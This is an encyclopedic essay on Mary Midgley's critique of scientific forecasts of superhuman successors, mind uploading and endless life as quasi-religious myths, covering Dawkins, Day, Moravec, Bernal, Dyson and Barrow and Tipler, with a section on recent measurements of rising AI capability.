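# Mary Midgley on machine transcendence as a quasi-religious myth

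## Who Midgley was and what she meant by a myth

Mary Midgley (1919–2018) was a British moral philosopher who wrote about animals, human nature and the larger claims people make in the name of science. From the 1980s she wrote repeatedly about predictions that humans will give way to superior successors, that minds will leave their bodies for machines, and that life will then fill space and never end. Respected scientists published these predictions, including J. D. Bernal, Freeman Dyson, and John Barrow with Frank Tipler. Midgley held that the predictions were myths of salvation presented as science. Her argument depends on an unusual notion of myth and on a way of reading scientists that drew criticism at least once.

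Midgley read classics and philosophy at Somerville College, Oxford, alongside the future novelist Iris Murdoch. After wartime work in the civil service and as a schoolteacher, she began a thesis on the ancient philosopher Plotinus but never finished it. She taught philosophy at Newcastle from 1962 to 1980. Her first book, *Beast and Man* (1978), came out when she was 59, and she later said she was glad of the delay because she hadn't known what she thought until then. She published prolifically afterwards, and *The Works of Mary Midgley* (Kidd, 2015) lists more than 280 items.

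*Beast and Man* argued that humans are animals with a nature of their own, much of it continuous with that of other species. In *Evolution as a Religion* (1985), Midgley turned to biologists who drew prophecies from evolution. *Science as Salvation* (1992) grew out of her Gifford Lectures, part of a long-running Scottish series on natural theology. It concentrated more on physicists, as the theologian Gustafson (1993) noted in his review, *Scientific Dreamers and Religious Speculation*. Midgley (2003) gave her fullest account of what she meant by a myth in *The Myths We Live By*, whose opening chapters rework a lecture she gave for Amnesty International in 1997.

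### Myths and plumbing

Midgley uses "myths" to mean "imaginative patterns", networks of symbols that suggest particular ways of interpreting the world, rather than lies or free-standing stories. Her first example is the machine. Clockwork automata fascinated seventeenth-century scientists, who hoped to extend the clockwork model from the solar system to all knowledge. Physics has since largely dropped the model, but people still readily think of living things, including themselves, as the kind of thing humans could make and might decide to remake. Midgley finds this view in confident phrases such as "genetic engineering".

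The picture of a person as a machine can influence people even if nobody asserts it. People encounter far more facts than they can attend to, and how they imagine the world determines which ones they pick out. Only then do they form the official, literal thoughts that they can state and argue over. Midgley also describes how images move between science and ordinary life. Scientists borrow an everyday concept, such as competition between self-interested individuals, and use it in a theory. The concept then returns to ordinary life in altered form, apparently with the authority of science behind it.

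A myth in this sense can be true. In *Evolution as a Religion*, an article that shares its title with her 1985 book, Midgley (1987) called evolution the creation myth of our age. She meant that the idea has great symbolic power, whether or not it is true, and she said at once that she was not calling it false. She accepted Darwin's theory and thought that others should take it more seriously.

On this broad definition, everyone thinks inside some myth, so calling a forecast a myth is not yet an objection to it. Midgley must also show that the myth distorts what people notice, or that it is presented as having support it lacks. This step is easy to skip because "myth" in everyday English already means something untrue.

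Midgley called the work of examining such patterns philosophical plumbing. She compared concepts to pipes under a floor, which people ignore until something goes wrong and someone has to take up the floorboards. Repair is usually slow. She distrusted Descartes's picture of demolishing the old city of thought and building a better one on open ground, because she thought large ideas don't vanish when someone declares them dead. They gradually change into something else, and people may then fail to recognise them.

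### Science as a faith

The myth that mattered most to her was that of omnicompetent science, the belief that physical science can answer every kind of question, including questions of value. Later writers usually call this scientism. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, held that no question is in principle beyond science. The biologist Conrad Waddington went further in 1941, writing that "Science by itself is able to provide mankind with a way of life". He added that, as far as he could see, no other attitude of mind was adequate to the job.

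Midgley thinks that the meaning of "science" shifts when people claim that science can solve human problems. Measurements and chemical compositions cannot tell anyone how to live. Her best illustration is a 1960 speech in which Jawaharlal Nehru, then India's prime minister, told an audience of scientists that science alone could solve hunger, illiteracy and superstition. Midgley replies that he would also need good laws, honest politicians and some knowledge of history, and that he knew this. In her view, he had included all of these in "science", along with the humane ethics of the Enlightenment, without noticing that the ethics was separate and that chemistry could not guarantee it.

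In her 1992 article *The Idea of Salvation Through Science*, Midgley partly defends Waddington by pointing out that he counted Marxist and Freudian theory as science, along with almost any idea that people then called modern. This broad definition makes his claim less absurd, but also much less about science.

For Midgley, an outlook becomes a faith when it gives people a sense of having a place in an ordered whole greater than themselves, whose aims give point to their own and can make sacrifice reasonable. This sense matters more than believing any extra facts. Marxism and Taoism are faiths by this standard, but devotion to golf is not, because there is no system of thought behind it to justify putting golf first. She thought that where many people have no official religion, those whose lives lack meaning seize on new faiths of this kind, which then develop familiar religious features without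 anyone planning them, such as prophecies, priesthoods, heresy-hunting and the promise of a future heaven.

Her fullest example is the work of the biologist Edward O. Wilson. In *Sociobiology* (1975) he described the social sciences and the humanities as the last branches of biology still waiting to be included in modern evolutionary theory. In *On Human Nature* (1978) he asked how to divert the power of religion to serve science, and offered the story of the universe since the big bang as an "alternative mythology". Midgley separates three components that Wilson ran together. The first is wonder at the natural world, which she thinks entirely proper and a real contribution of science to spiritual life. The second is what she considers an absurdly inflated view of how much his own science, or any science, contributes to understanding that world. The third is the hope of an ever-improving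 human future on earth, which she thinks nothing in physical science justifies.

This reading takes little interpretation, because Wilson used the word "mythology" himself. He also wrote that "blind hopes" would keep the scientific spirit strong, and Midgley made much of the word "blind", perhaps too much. Wilson was writing of a "Promethean spirit", and in Aeschylus's play Prometheus gives mortals blind hopes so that they will stop foreseeing their deaths, so the phrase looks like a deliberate allusion. In using it, Wilson still conceded that the hopes do not rest on evidence. Midgley was fair to him afterwards, crediting him in a note to the 1987 article with learning from controversy and with giving the humanities a lasting place in his later book *Biophilia*.

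### The Stephensons and their backers

Midgley did not object to faith as such. She wrote that people who doubted that genetic engineering or artificial intelligence would produce improved humans were usually accused of lacking faith in science. Their critics would remind them that in the early days of locomotives people did not believe anyone could travel at more than twenty miles an hour, and would argue that the doubters should show the same faith as the railway pioneers George and Robert Stephenson and their backers.

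Midgley agrees that the Stephensons needed faith, as does anyone attempting a bold advance in science or technology. But they were experienced engineers who tested their work at every step and could, to some extent, give reasons for their confidence. Their backers could see some of those reasons and form a direct impression of the two men and how they worked. This was limited, "open-eyed" faith. The prophets of superhuman beings ask for the same trust in a technology that exists only in imagination, without offering similar grounds for it. She calls this blind faith.

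Midgley's test does not separate science from everything else, since there is as much bad science around as bad history or bad law. To apply it, one considers what a backer could inspect, including whether anyone has tried the early steps, whether the proposer can give reasons, and whether those reasons justify the proposer's level of confidence.

The example shows two limits of this test. First, open-eyed faith comes in degrees, because an investor who put money in before the first trial had weaker grounds for confidence than one who had ridden on the line. The test's verdict on a forecast can therefore change over time, since a forecast that was blind when its author made it may later acquire an engineering record. Second, a forecast that fails the test can still come true, because failing shows only that the forecaster was more confident than the grounds justified.

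The railway example also shows that Midgley had little against science. She wrote that in exposing scientistic rhetoric she was "not attacking science but defending it against dangerous misconstructions", and she acknowledged that most scientists do not write this kind of prophecy and that many deplore it. She was not defending religious belief either. Gustafson describes her as a nontheistic humanist, and he warned religious readers looking for a weapon against science that they would not find one in her work. She argued that if this is the only life anyone has, it is all the more scandalous that so many people spend it in misery, and salvation cannot wait for a planned future state.

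### The quarrel over selfish genes

All of this depends on Midgley having read the scientists correctly, and in her best-known dispute she at least partly misread them. Richard Dawkins, an Oxford zoologist, published *The Selfish Gene* in 1976. Two years later the philosopher J. L. Mackie drew on it for lessons about morality in the journal *Philosophy*. Midgley answered both men in the same journal in 1979 with *Gene-juggling*, which begins with the remark that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. She alleged that Dawkins's central point was that human emotional nature is exclusively self-interested, and that he reached it by attributing the same emotional nature to genes.

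She foresaw the defence that this was only a metaphor. She argued that a scientific model is a carefully pruned metaphor. Biologists who speak of a "mechanism" have dropped the suggestion that it had an inventor, and they are not entitled to bring it back when it suits them. Talk of selfish genes must likewise drop the suggestion of conscious motive. On her reading, Dawkins occasionally disowned that suggestion but relied on it whenever he moved from genes to people. Her best evidence was a sentence in his first chapter that recommends teaching generosity and altruism "because we are born selfish".

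Dawkins did not use the defence that Midgley had ruled out. Dawkins (1981) replied, in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, that biologists who call something selfish are applying a definition, not describing emotions or speaking metaphorically. An entity is altruistic if it behaves so as to increase another's welfare at its own expense, and selfish if it does the opposite, where "welfare" means chances of survival. Motive is irrelevant. An oak tree that grew fewer leaves than would suit it best, and so spared the saplings beneath it from harmful shade, would count as altruistic. He had printed the definition in his book, it was standard in his field, and he asked whether she would also forbid physicists to say that particles have charm.

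She also got the direction of his argument wrong. He used selfishness at the level of genes to explain why animals are often unselfish. Genes that make a mother look after her young help those young survive, and the young often carry the same genes, so maternal care spreads.

Midgley had also objected that Dawkins's scheme required every piece of behaviour to have its own gene, which is bad genetics. He answered that a gene "for" something is only a gene responsible for a difference between individuals. Changing one word in a recipe may change the whole cake, although no crumb corresponds to that word.

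Dawkins was right about the definition and the direction of the argument. Jeremy Stangroom, an editor at *The Philosophers' Magazine*, reached the same verdict after going through the exchange in *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*. He also cites the writer Andrew Brown, who is usually sympathetic to Midgley but thought that any impartial reader of the reply would see that she had misunderstood. Stangroom attributes the mistake to politics. He says critics find social Darwinism, the doctrine that evolution justifies ruthless competition, in books like this one because they are looking for it.

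In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, her answer to Dawkins, Midgley (1983) apologised for losing her temper and explained that she had been indignant at the help the language of selfish genes gave to social Darwinism. She kept her basic objections but argued for them differently. She now argued that a technical sense should be a narrower part of a word's ordinary meaning, and that Dawkins's sense of "selfish" falls outside it, because the word ordinarily describes a motive. Biologists could have said "self-replicating" instead. Nobody misunderstands the "charm" of quarks, because the everyday sense would be nonsense there, but sentences about selfishness still make sense in the everyday way, as a familiar cynicism about people. Dawkins had also put the word in his title and written of "ruthless selfishness" two pages before he defined the term. Midgley thought a specialist paper could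 rely on its definitions, but a book for the general public that opens by asking whether life has a meaning had to meet a stricter standard.

Midgley's later argument against Dawkins is better than the one she made in 1979, but narrower. It shows that his language was misleading, whereas she had first accused him of holding a false theory of human motives. The same objection applies to her use of "myth". Like Dawkins with "selfish", she took a word with a strong popular meaning, redefined it, in her case to remove the implication of falsehood, and put it in her titles. She could answer that symbolic power has always been part of what "myth" means, whereas motive is central to "selfish", but readers will still take "myth" as an accusation.

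Two of Midgley's points survive her exchange with Dawkins. He denied believing that people are fundamentally selfish, but he did not address the sentence in which he had written that they are born selfish. He also insisted that humans are survival machines, robots blindly programmed to preserve their genes, and that this was literally true, given how biologists define certain key words. Midgley replied that he had defined only "gene" and "selfish", while the words that needed attention were "machine", "vehicle" and "blindly programmed". Literal programming requires an agent. A biologist might say that "program" no longer implies a programmer, just as "mechanism" no longer implies an inventor. By Midgley's own account of models, that use would be legitimate if someone had pruned the implication from the word, but Dawkins had not shown that anyone had.

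Midgley's paraphrases of other scientists are therefore no substitute for their texts. When an author relies on a stated definition or a calculation, as Dyson did in his physics journal article on the far future, she may have mistaken a technical claim for a rhetorical one, so the original has to be checked first. Her readings are more reliable for passages like Wilson's, in which a scientist sets aside technical work and tells general readers what to hope for.

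## The forecast of superhuman successors

William Day's *Genesis on Planet Earth* (1979) is mostly a sober book about how life began. Day, a molecular biologist, discusses proteins and weighs rival accounts of the primal soup. In the last chapter, he predicts that a new species, "Omega man", will emerge from humanity and enter dimensions of time and space beyond present comprehension. Midgley used the passage in her 1987 article as a leading example of what this section calls the escalator myth, the belief that evolution rises steadily from lifeless matter through plants and animals to humans, and must carry on to something higher. She had also given the idea a chapter, "The Irresistible Escalator", in *Evolution as a Religion*.

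Day argues that evolution is essentially a development of intelligence, so humanity should in time produce a more intelligent type. He predicts that humans will splinter into groups with different mental faculties, which will become separate species, and that Omega man will emerge from among them, perhaps with "mechanical amplification". Because the major steps in evolution have come at ever shorter intervals, Day thinks the next could come in under 10,000 years. Ordinary evolution is too slow for that, so he concludes that "Man will make him". Midgley takes this to mean genetic engineering.

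The conclusion undercuts the timetable because the shrinking intervals, if they are real, show how fast natural selection worked in the past, not how soon a laboratory will succeed. Midgley thinks Day's confidence comes from a wish, and she cites his remark about what must be true if evolution is to reach "a next higher form". He needs there to be a next form, so when one route is ruled out he looks for another. She would drop the idea of a next form and have people make the best of the capacities they already have, including their great powers of social adaptation.

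Darwin's theory does not support Day's forecast. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms leave offspring in a particular environment. It can explain a lineage that grows more complex, one that hardly changes, and one that loses organs its ancestors had. Midgley compares the resulting pattern to a radiating bush or a seaweed, in which no branch is the main stem. The theory therefore gives no reason to single out intelligence as the point of evolution, or to expect that any past increase will continue.

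Midgley traces the escalator to Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck and to Herbert Spencer, who popularised it under the name "evolution". Spencer believed that one law of increasing heterogeneity governed inorganic matter, living things and societies. One of his followers boasted that the theory covered everything "from gas to genius" and was older than Darwin's. Day could at least use a law like Spencer's to argue that something must come after humans. Darwin, by contrast, wrote that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists". He was less consistent than Midgley suggests, since he predicts in the last chapter of *On the Origin of Species* that bodily and mental endowments "will tend to progress towards perfection". But her argument depends only on his mechanism, which has no built-in direction.

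Some scientists told Midgley that such passages come in the first or last chapters of books, where everyone knows they are not meant seriously. She thought this made matters worse, because those chapters are aimed at the general public. Plato also put myths at the end of serious arguments, but he labelled them as myths and explained what they were for.

### Choosing and designing a superior being

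Even if evolution gives no reason to expect superhumans, someone might still build them. The biologist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, said that the main obstacle to making supermen was ignorance of "the biochemistry of the object that we are trying to produce". Midgley replies that nobody has identified the object either. She asks whether it should be a super-Einstein, a super-Buddha or a super-Napoleon, or some common factor designed by a committee, and where the superwomen come in. Someone who knew the complete biochemistry of the brain would still need some other basis for choosing.

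People who forecast a superhuman successor usually say that it should simply be more intelligent. Midgley thinks this assumes that people need more of what intelligence tests measure, and that this is a single heritable characteristic with its own gene or genes. She calls the test score a compromise that suits the social sciences, and sees no more reason to expect separate genes for it than for speed in racehorses. The tests also measure only cleverness, and clever people can be as weak or wicked as stupid ones. In ordinary use, "intelligence" also covers imagination, sensibility, good sense and decent aims.

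The racehorse is a poor example, because breeders can select for speed without finding a gene for it, and a trait with many components can still increase. A contributor to *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on AI Ethics*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about physical fitness. One person sprints better and another jumps higher, but the abilities correlate strongly enough that people can say roughly how fit someone is. The philosopher David Chalmers assumes even less. According to the blog post *The Singularity: Overview and Framework* (2012), he argued that there need be no general property called intelligence, as long as people can build machines with some capacity that amplifies itself and correlates with other useful capacities, such as the ability to do science.

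These replies refute the argument that intelligence cannot be increased because it is not a single quantity, but they do not show that decent aims increase with intelligence. Midgley's distinction between being clever and using cleverness well therefore still holds, although her claims about genetics do little to support it.

She next argues that a lesser being cannot design a greater one. She calls the idea that it could do so apparently incoherent, and asks whether a child could invent an adult, a fool a genius, or a crook an honest person. In her view, designers project their faults into their work, and the more ambitious the work, the more glaring the faults. If an earlier century had built its own superman, she says, people today would know just which faults to expect in it.

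This rules out superior abilities only if designers can never build an ability they lack. That premise is false. Midgley's own Darwinism gives the clearest counterexample, because natural selection has no intelligence and yet produced human brains. Programmers have also written chess programs that beat them. A builder can set up trial and error without knowing what the result will look like, as long as there is some way to recognise success.

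In chess that is easy, since anyone can see who won. It is harder with honesty and wisdom, because someone has to decide what counts as a good result, and their blind spots affect the choice. So the crook is a better example than the child. Children often grow up to outdo their teachers at mathematics, but a crook who sets the standard of honesty may never notice that it is wrong.

Midgley also attacks the appeal to human destiny, which holds that intelligence will go further and that people must help it do so. She compares this to the Gospel of Matthew, where things are done so that a prophecy might be fulfilled, and to Marxist writing about the revolution. The certainty of an outcome cannot create a duty to bring it about, and if the outcome depends on what people do, its supporters have to show that it is better than the alternatives.

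Midgley takes Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, as an example, but she reads too much into what he wrote. In the sentence she quotes, Crick says that if humanity avoids disaster, "we can expect to see major efforts" to improve human nature within ten thousand years. He predicts attempts, but he doesn't promise that they will succeed or say that we have a duty to make them. Her argument also has a limit. People who are sure that a flood is coming have good reason to build barriers, and in the same way, a belief that superior machines are inevitable could justify trying to influence what they are like, though not welcoming them.

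### Stock, Kurzweil and the Extropians

In *The New Alchemy*, chapter 17 of *The Myths We Live By*, Midgley returns to Lederberg and his word "algeny", which he modelled on "alchemy". It names the view that species are fluid stages on a path along which engineers can in principle move any organism. The alchemists thought that all metals were turning into gold and that their own work sped up the process. Midgley sees the same hope in biologists who want to perfect humanity. She answers that a species is a set of parts suited to one another and to a way of life. Zoos can breed lion-tiger hybrids, but these animals could not survive in the habitat of either parent. This is a good objection to treating genes as interchangeable parts, but a weaker one to the idea of superhumans, who would not have to live in the wild.

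Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil appear on only one page of the chapter, in a quotation from Gregory Stock's *Redesigning Humans*. Stock cites Kurzweil's prediction that people will connect their brains to machines until "the essence of our thinking has fully migrated" to the new machinery, with the neural connections perfected by 2029. He also cites Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) for the claim that human-equivalent computers "will figure out how to build superhuman ones". Midgley replies to Stock and does not examine Moravec's or Kurzweil's reasons there, so that page is not a critique of *Mind Children*. Her main targets in *Science as Salvation* were Bernal, Dyson, and Barrow and Tipler.

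Stock realised that some readers would not want these changes. Midgley says that he sometimes tells them their reluctance hardly matters, because everyone else wants the changes and they will happen anyway, and sometimes urges them to find the courage to follow their spiritual destiny. Stock writes of "offering ourselves as vessels" for transformation. Midgley points out that the vessels would really be "our unfortunate descendants", and that people would probably be even less willing to volunteer themselves. Every generation shapes the next without asking it, so choosing for descendants cannot be wrong in itself. But by saying "we", Midgley argues, Stock claims a volunteer's courage for a risk that other people will run.

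Stock also admits that nobody knows where the journey leads, and calls embracing it "an act of extraordinary faith". He reasons, sensibly, that people who give up utopian pictures may work harder to make the process serve them. But they would need some idea of what would serve them. Midgley calls confidence in an unspecified goal "I-know-not-whattery" and asks where such confidence is supposed to come from.

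The Extropians were an early group in transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. In an open letter to Mother Nature, which Stock quotes, they thank her for her work, complain about ageing and death, and announce a series of amendments, including one to "reshape our motivational patterns and emotional responses". Midgley asks how they know that, with different motives, they would still want to continue the project.

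The objection does not apply to every change of motive. A smoker who takes a drug to remove a craving keeps the aims that led to taking it. The Extropians could answer that they would also make one change at a time, but the person judging the second change would already have been altered by the first. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) describes such a sequence without treating it as a problem. People whose minds ran a thousand times faster on a computer would first want to delay boredom. Their thoughts would then become so involved that they needed more short-term memory, and these would be "but the first of many changes". Each change might seem sensible to the person making it, although the person who made the first might have rejected the final result.

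Midgley returned to the subject in *What Is Philosophy For?* (2018), written in the last year of her life. By then such forecasts were usually called the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves itself beyond human understanding or control. The part of the book called "Mindlessness and machine-worship" ends with a chapter on "Oracles", and the next part opens with "What kind of singularity?" and "Can intelligence be measured?". The second of these revives her 1987 dispute with people who believed in test scores. According to John Shand's review *What Is Philosophy For?* (2021), the book argues more broadly that scientific materialism is only one way of talking about the world, and that talk based on subjective awareness is equally valid. On that view, a score could be accurate and still leave out much of what people want to know about a mind. This argument would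 not count against a forecast that concerned only what machines can do.

### Moravec's calculation

The main forecast in *Mind Children* would stand even if everything Midgley wrote about Darwin were correct, because Moravec's dates come from an estimate of computing power. He does use evolutionary language, calling the change a "genetic takeover" and saying that human DNA will have "lost the evolutionary race to a new kind of competition".

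Moravec began with the retina, the best understood large part of the human nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each signalling some feature of the image, such as an edge or a movement, about ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, which gives a billion instructions per second for the retina. The brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain.

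That was 10,000 times the power of a Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer, and about a million times that of a typical desk computer. On his chart, the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century. At that rate, computing would become a million times cheaper in forty years, so a personal computer would match the brain around 2029. He expected a supercomputer to do so in a little over twenty years.

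Moravec's estimate of the computing power required changed over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1970s he had put it at one trillion operations per second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach it in about ten years. For his later book *Robot*, he scaled up from the retina by volume, which raised the figure to 100 trillion. He still expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed by about 2030, because computing costs had begun to fall faster. He noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a machine that ran at over 10 trillion operations per second. Anyone can check these steps and dispute the factor of 10,000, which is more than Day offered his readers. The hardware forecast does fairly well by Midgley's own test of reasoned faith.

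Moravec had much less to go on for the software than for the hardware. He thought that robotics would make the fastest progress by adding abilities a few at a time, roughly in the order in which animals had evolved them. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, his review of the book for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) complained that Moravec passed over the central controversy of his field, whether there is anything humans do that machines never could. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose went further in *The New York Review of Books* in 1990. He believed that thinking is not computation and that computers would never achieve genuine understanding, though he allowed that the forecast "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one" if thinking is computation. His main complaint, which Midgley could also have made, was that Moravec did not make clear where established science ended and wild speculation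 began.

### What rising ability settles

Researchers can now measure how much machines can do, regardless of what the machines understand. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

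METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but one plausible systematic error would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

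There is also evidence that machines can help to build better machines, the step Stock took from Moravec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of the AI company Anthropic. The study found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can inspect only part of the basis for these findings.

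Darwin's caution still applies, since no law guarantees that a trend will continue. But these trends have known causes and recent measurements, which the escalator never had. Together with the chess programs that beat their programmers, they are enough to rebut Midgley's doubt that a lesser being could make a more capable one. The trends also rebut her argument that superman-building is too slow to be of use against famine or the arms race. She objected that "People are not fruit flies" and take twenty years to grow up, but software developers do not have to wait for a generation to grow up.

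AI models improve more slowly at tasks where success is hard to score. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Midgley's contrast between cleverness and good sense, but her case should not depend on them, because models may close the gap. Her stronger point is that a model with excellent judgement would still need aims, and its makers would have to decide which aims were good.

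No measurement shows that machine succession, in which intelligent machines replace humans as the leading form of life, would be good. Midgley says that evidence supports predictions, while considerations of value support ideals. Moravec does offer an ideal at the end of *Mind Children*, where he says that he has argued for guiding evolution towards "further improved vision", so that new worlds may come into view. That is a reason to value knowledge and exploration, but it doesn't explain why they should outrank everything else people care about, or why humans should give up their place to get more of them.

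The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who held a gentler version of the faith in Omega man, worried about what it offered everyone else. He asked whether the "multitudes" were superfluous, and answered that the forgotten majority had not lived in vain, provided they too had tried to climb, because without many climbers, perhaps nobody would reach the summit. Midgley asked in what spirit anyone could write that as the epitaph for nearly all the human race. In Moravec's future, machines do the rest of the climbing, so the roboticists would also be among those who never reach the summit.

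## Leaving the body and living for ever

Humans could still rise as high as the machines if their minds could leave their bodies. Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. It combines the hopes of escaping the body and living for ever, which Midgley traced through three scientific works. The first appeared in 1929, before electronic computers existed.

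### Bernal's brain in a cylinder

J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist, was still in his twenties when he published *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He began with efficiency, arguing that a civilised worker's limbs are "mere parasites" that consume nine-tenths of the energy in food and also need exercise. He proposed that people should spend their first 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder with an artificial blood supply and connect its nerves to telescopes, microscopes, radio and a set of limbs like a crustacean's.

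Electrical links could later join several brains into one compound mind. Older members would pass their memories to the common stock before they died, and new members would replace them, so the whole need never die. Synthetic parts could also replace brain cells, and Bernal thought this "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". In the end, humanity might become clouds of atoms communicating by radiation, or perhaps turn into light. Bernal imagined colonists living in hollow globes ten miles across, and expected their descendants to turn the stars into efficient heat engines.

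Midgley saw "an extraordinary, paranoid revulsion from the human body" in Bernal's passage about limbs. She thought its deadpan tone pressured readers into treating a ludicrous vision as a practical proposal. But she stops quoting two sentences before Bernal says his account "must be taken rather as a fable". The omission is only slightly unfair to him, because he later gives the scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring".

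Bernal also writes that the connections between body and mind "must exceed our imagination", and that the psychological effects of the surgery might wreck the whole organism. He expected people to go ahead anyway, and admired them for it. He is more openly contemptuous of the people left behind. Scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, might become a new species and keep the rest on Earth in a "human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants never noticed.

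Midgley connected contempt for the body with a habit of picturing reason as male, and the body and nature as female. The editorial *Pork Pie in the Sky*, on *Science as Salvation*, repeats one of her examples, a Dr J. H. Bennet who wrote in *The Lancet* in 1870 that many white men had the power of "penetrating beyond the existing limits of knowledge", and that he was not aware of any women who shared it. To someone who thinks this way, leaving the body behind looks like an advance. Bernal's scheme fits the pattern in one respect, since his people begin life in an "ectogenetic factory", outside any woman's body. But women may also want to escape pain, illness or pregnancy. The imagery helps explain why thinkers ranked intellect above the body, but it cannot show that people have no good reason to change their bodies.

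### Dyson's hibernating society

The physicist Freeman Dyson acknowledged Bernal's influence and added calculations. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) asked whether life could last for ever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He first had to ask whether consciousness depends on the matter of the brain or only on its structure. If it depends on matter, life ends when the warm places run out. Dyson called himself a philosophical optimist and adopted "structure" as a working hypothesis, which would allow life to move into a computer or a cloud of charged dust.

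He then assumed that a creature copied into a form at half the temperature would live exactly as before, but at half the speed. It would not notice the change, because its thoughts would slow down along with everything else. It would need only a quarter of the power, since each step of thought would use half as much energy and the creature would take half as many steps per second.

Cooling alone is not enough, because a body's capacity to radiate waste heat falls with the cube of its temperature, while the power it uses falls only with the square. Below a certain temperature, it would therefore overheat. Dyson's solution was hibernation, with life active for a shrinking fraction of the time and still radiating heat while it slept.

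In Dyson's example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent active both fall as $t^{-3/8}$, where $t$ is the age of the universe. Experienced time accumulates at a rate proportional to their product, $t^{-3/4}$, so the total grows as $t^{1/4}$, without limit. The rate of energy use is proportional to that product multiplied again by the temperature, so it falls as $t^{-9/8}$, fast enough for the total to remain finite. A society could therefore have endless experience on a limited supply of fuel. For a society as complex as present humanity, Dyson estimated that the total energy needed is about what the Sun radiates in eight hours.

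In her 1992 article, Midgley described Dyson's scheme for living for ever as a way of dodging the second law of thermodynamics, and imagined his descendants waking now and then to talk quietly about mathematics. The scheme does not break the second law, because every thought still produces entropy. Midgley also overlooks Dyson's scaling assumption when she jokes about slow living. Under that assumption, life would feel as quick as it does now.

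Midgley also quotes Dyson carelessly. She presents the claim that there will always be new things happening and new information coming in as his "happy result", but leaves out the condition that opens his sentence, "If my view of the future is correct". She also drops the phrase "new worlds to explore" without marking the omission, which makes Dyson's future sound more like an archive than he intended.

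Gustafson thought Dyson was more open about speculating than Midgley acknowledged, and quoted a later book in which Dyson gives up "any pretext of being scientifically respectable". The 1979 paper supports Gustafson. In it, Dyson calls his conclusions preliminary, says they may reflect his optimism, and admits he has no idea what would serve as nerve or muscle at such temperatures. But he published the work in a leading physics journal and hoped to make eschatology, the study of final destinies, "a respectable scientific discipline". He wanted scientists to take the speculation seriously, so Midgley was entitled to do the same.

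Midgley's best argument against Dyson concerns a different proposal, to adapt humans for outdoor life on Mars. *Pork Pie in the Sky* quotes her reply that a biologist who wanted to engineer winged pigs would first have to explain how to overcome the limits of the mammalian skeleton. Dyson meets that standard on heat and energy in the hibernation paper, where he identifies the obstacle himself and calculates a way past it. He does nothing comparable for the assumption that a mind is a structure that can move from one material to another.

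### Storing everything

John Barrow and Frank Tipler needed a universe that stops expanding and collapses. Dyson said such a universe gave him claustrophobia, and calculated that life there would need infinite energy for only a finite amount of experience. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), Barrow and Tipler were more hopeful. Their Final Anthropic Principle holds that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, in Counterbalance's wording, "once it comes into existence, it will never die out". Intelligent machines would carry human culture forward after humans were gone.

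The collapse ends at the Omega Point, where life controls all matter and has stored "all bits of information which it is logically possible to know". In a footnote, Barrow and Tipler suggest that a modern theologian might call the totality of life at this point omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the physicist David Deutsch's summary of the theory, in which the universe is finite in space and time, but memory, energy and the number of possible computing steps are unlimited. If thinking beings had thoughts faster and faster as the end approached, they could experience an endless life in a finite time.

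Midgley objected that Barrow and Tipler never explain why storing all this information would be good. She cited Aristotle's remark that storage is for use, and concluded that storage cannot be the aim of anything, let alone of everything. She assumed that Barrow and Tipler were describing an aim, but the words that close their passage, "And this is the end", may mean only that history stops there. Still, they claim that life must reach this state and give it attributes borrowed from God, which invites readers to admire it, and an enormous memory is not admirable in itself. The objection applies less to Dyson, who wanted memory to grow so that immortals would not have to erase their origins to make room for new experience.

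Midgley thought the real motive was to avoid death. According to her, these writers explicitly hold that life has no meaning now unless the species goes on for ever. Dyson does not say this in his paper. He dislikes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the universe seems pointless, but someone can prefer an endless future without finding a finite life worthless.

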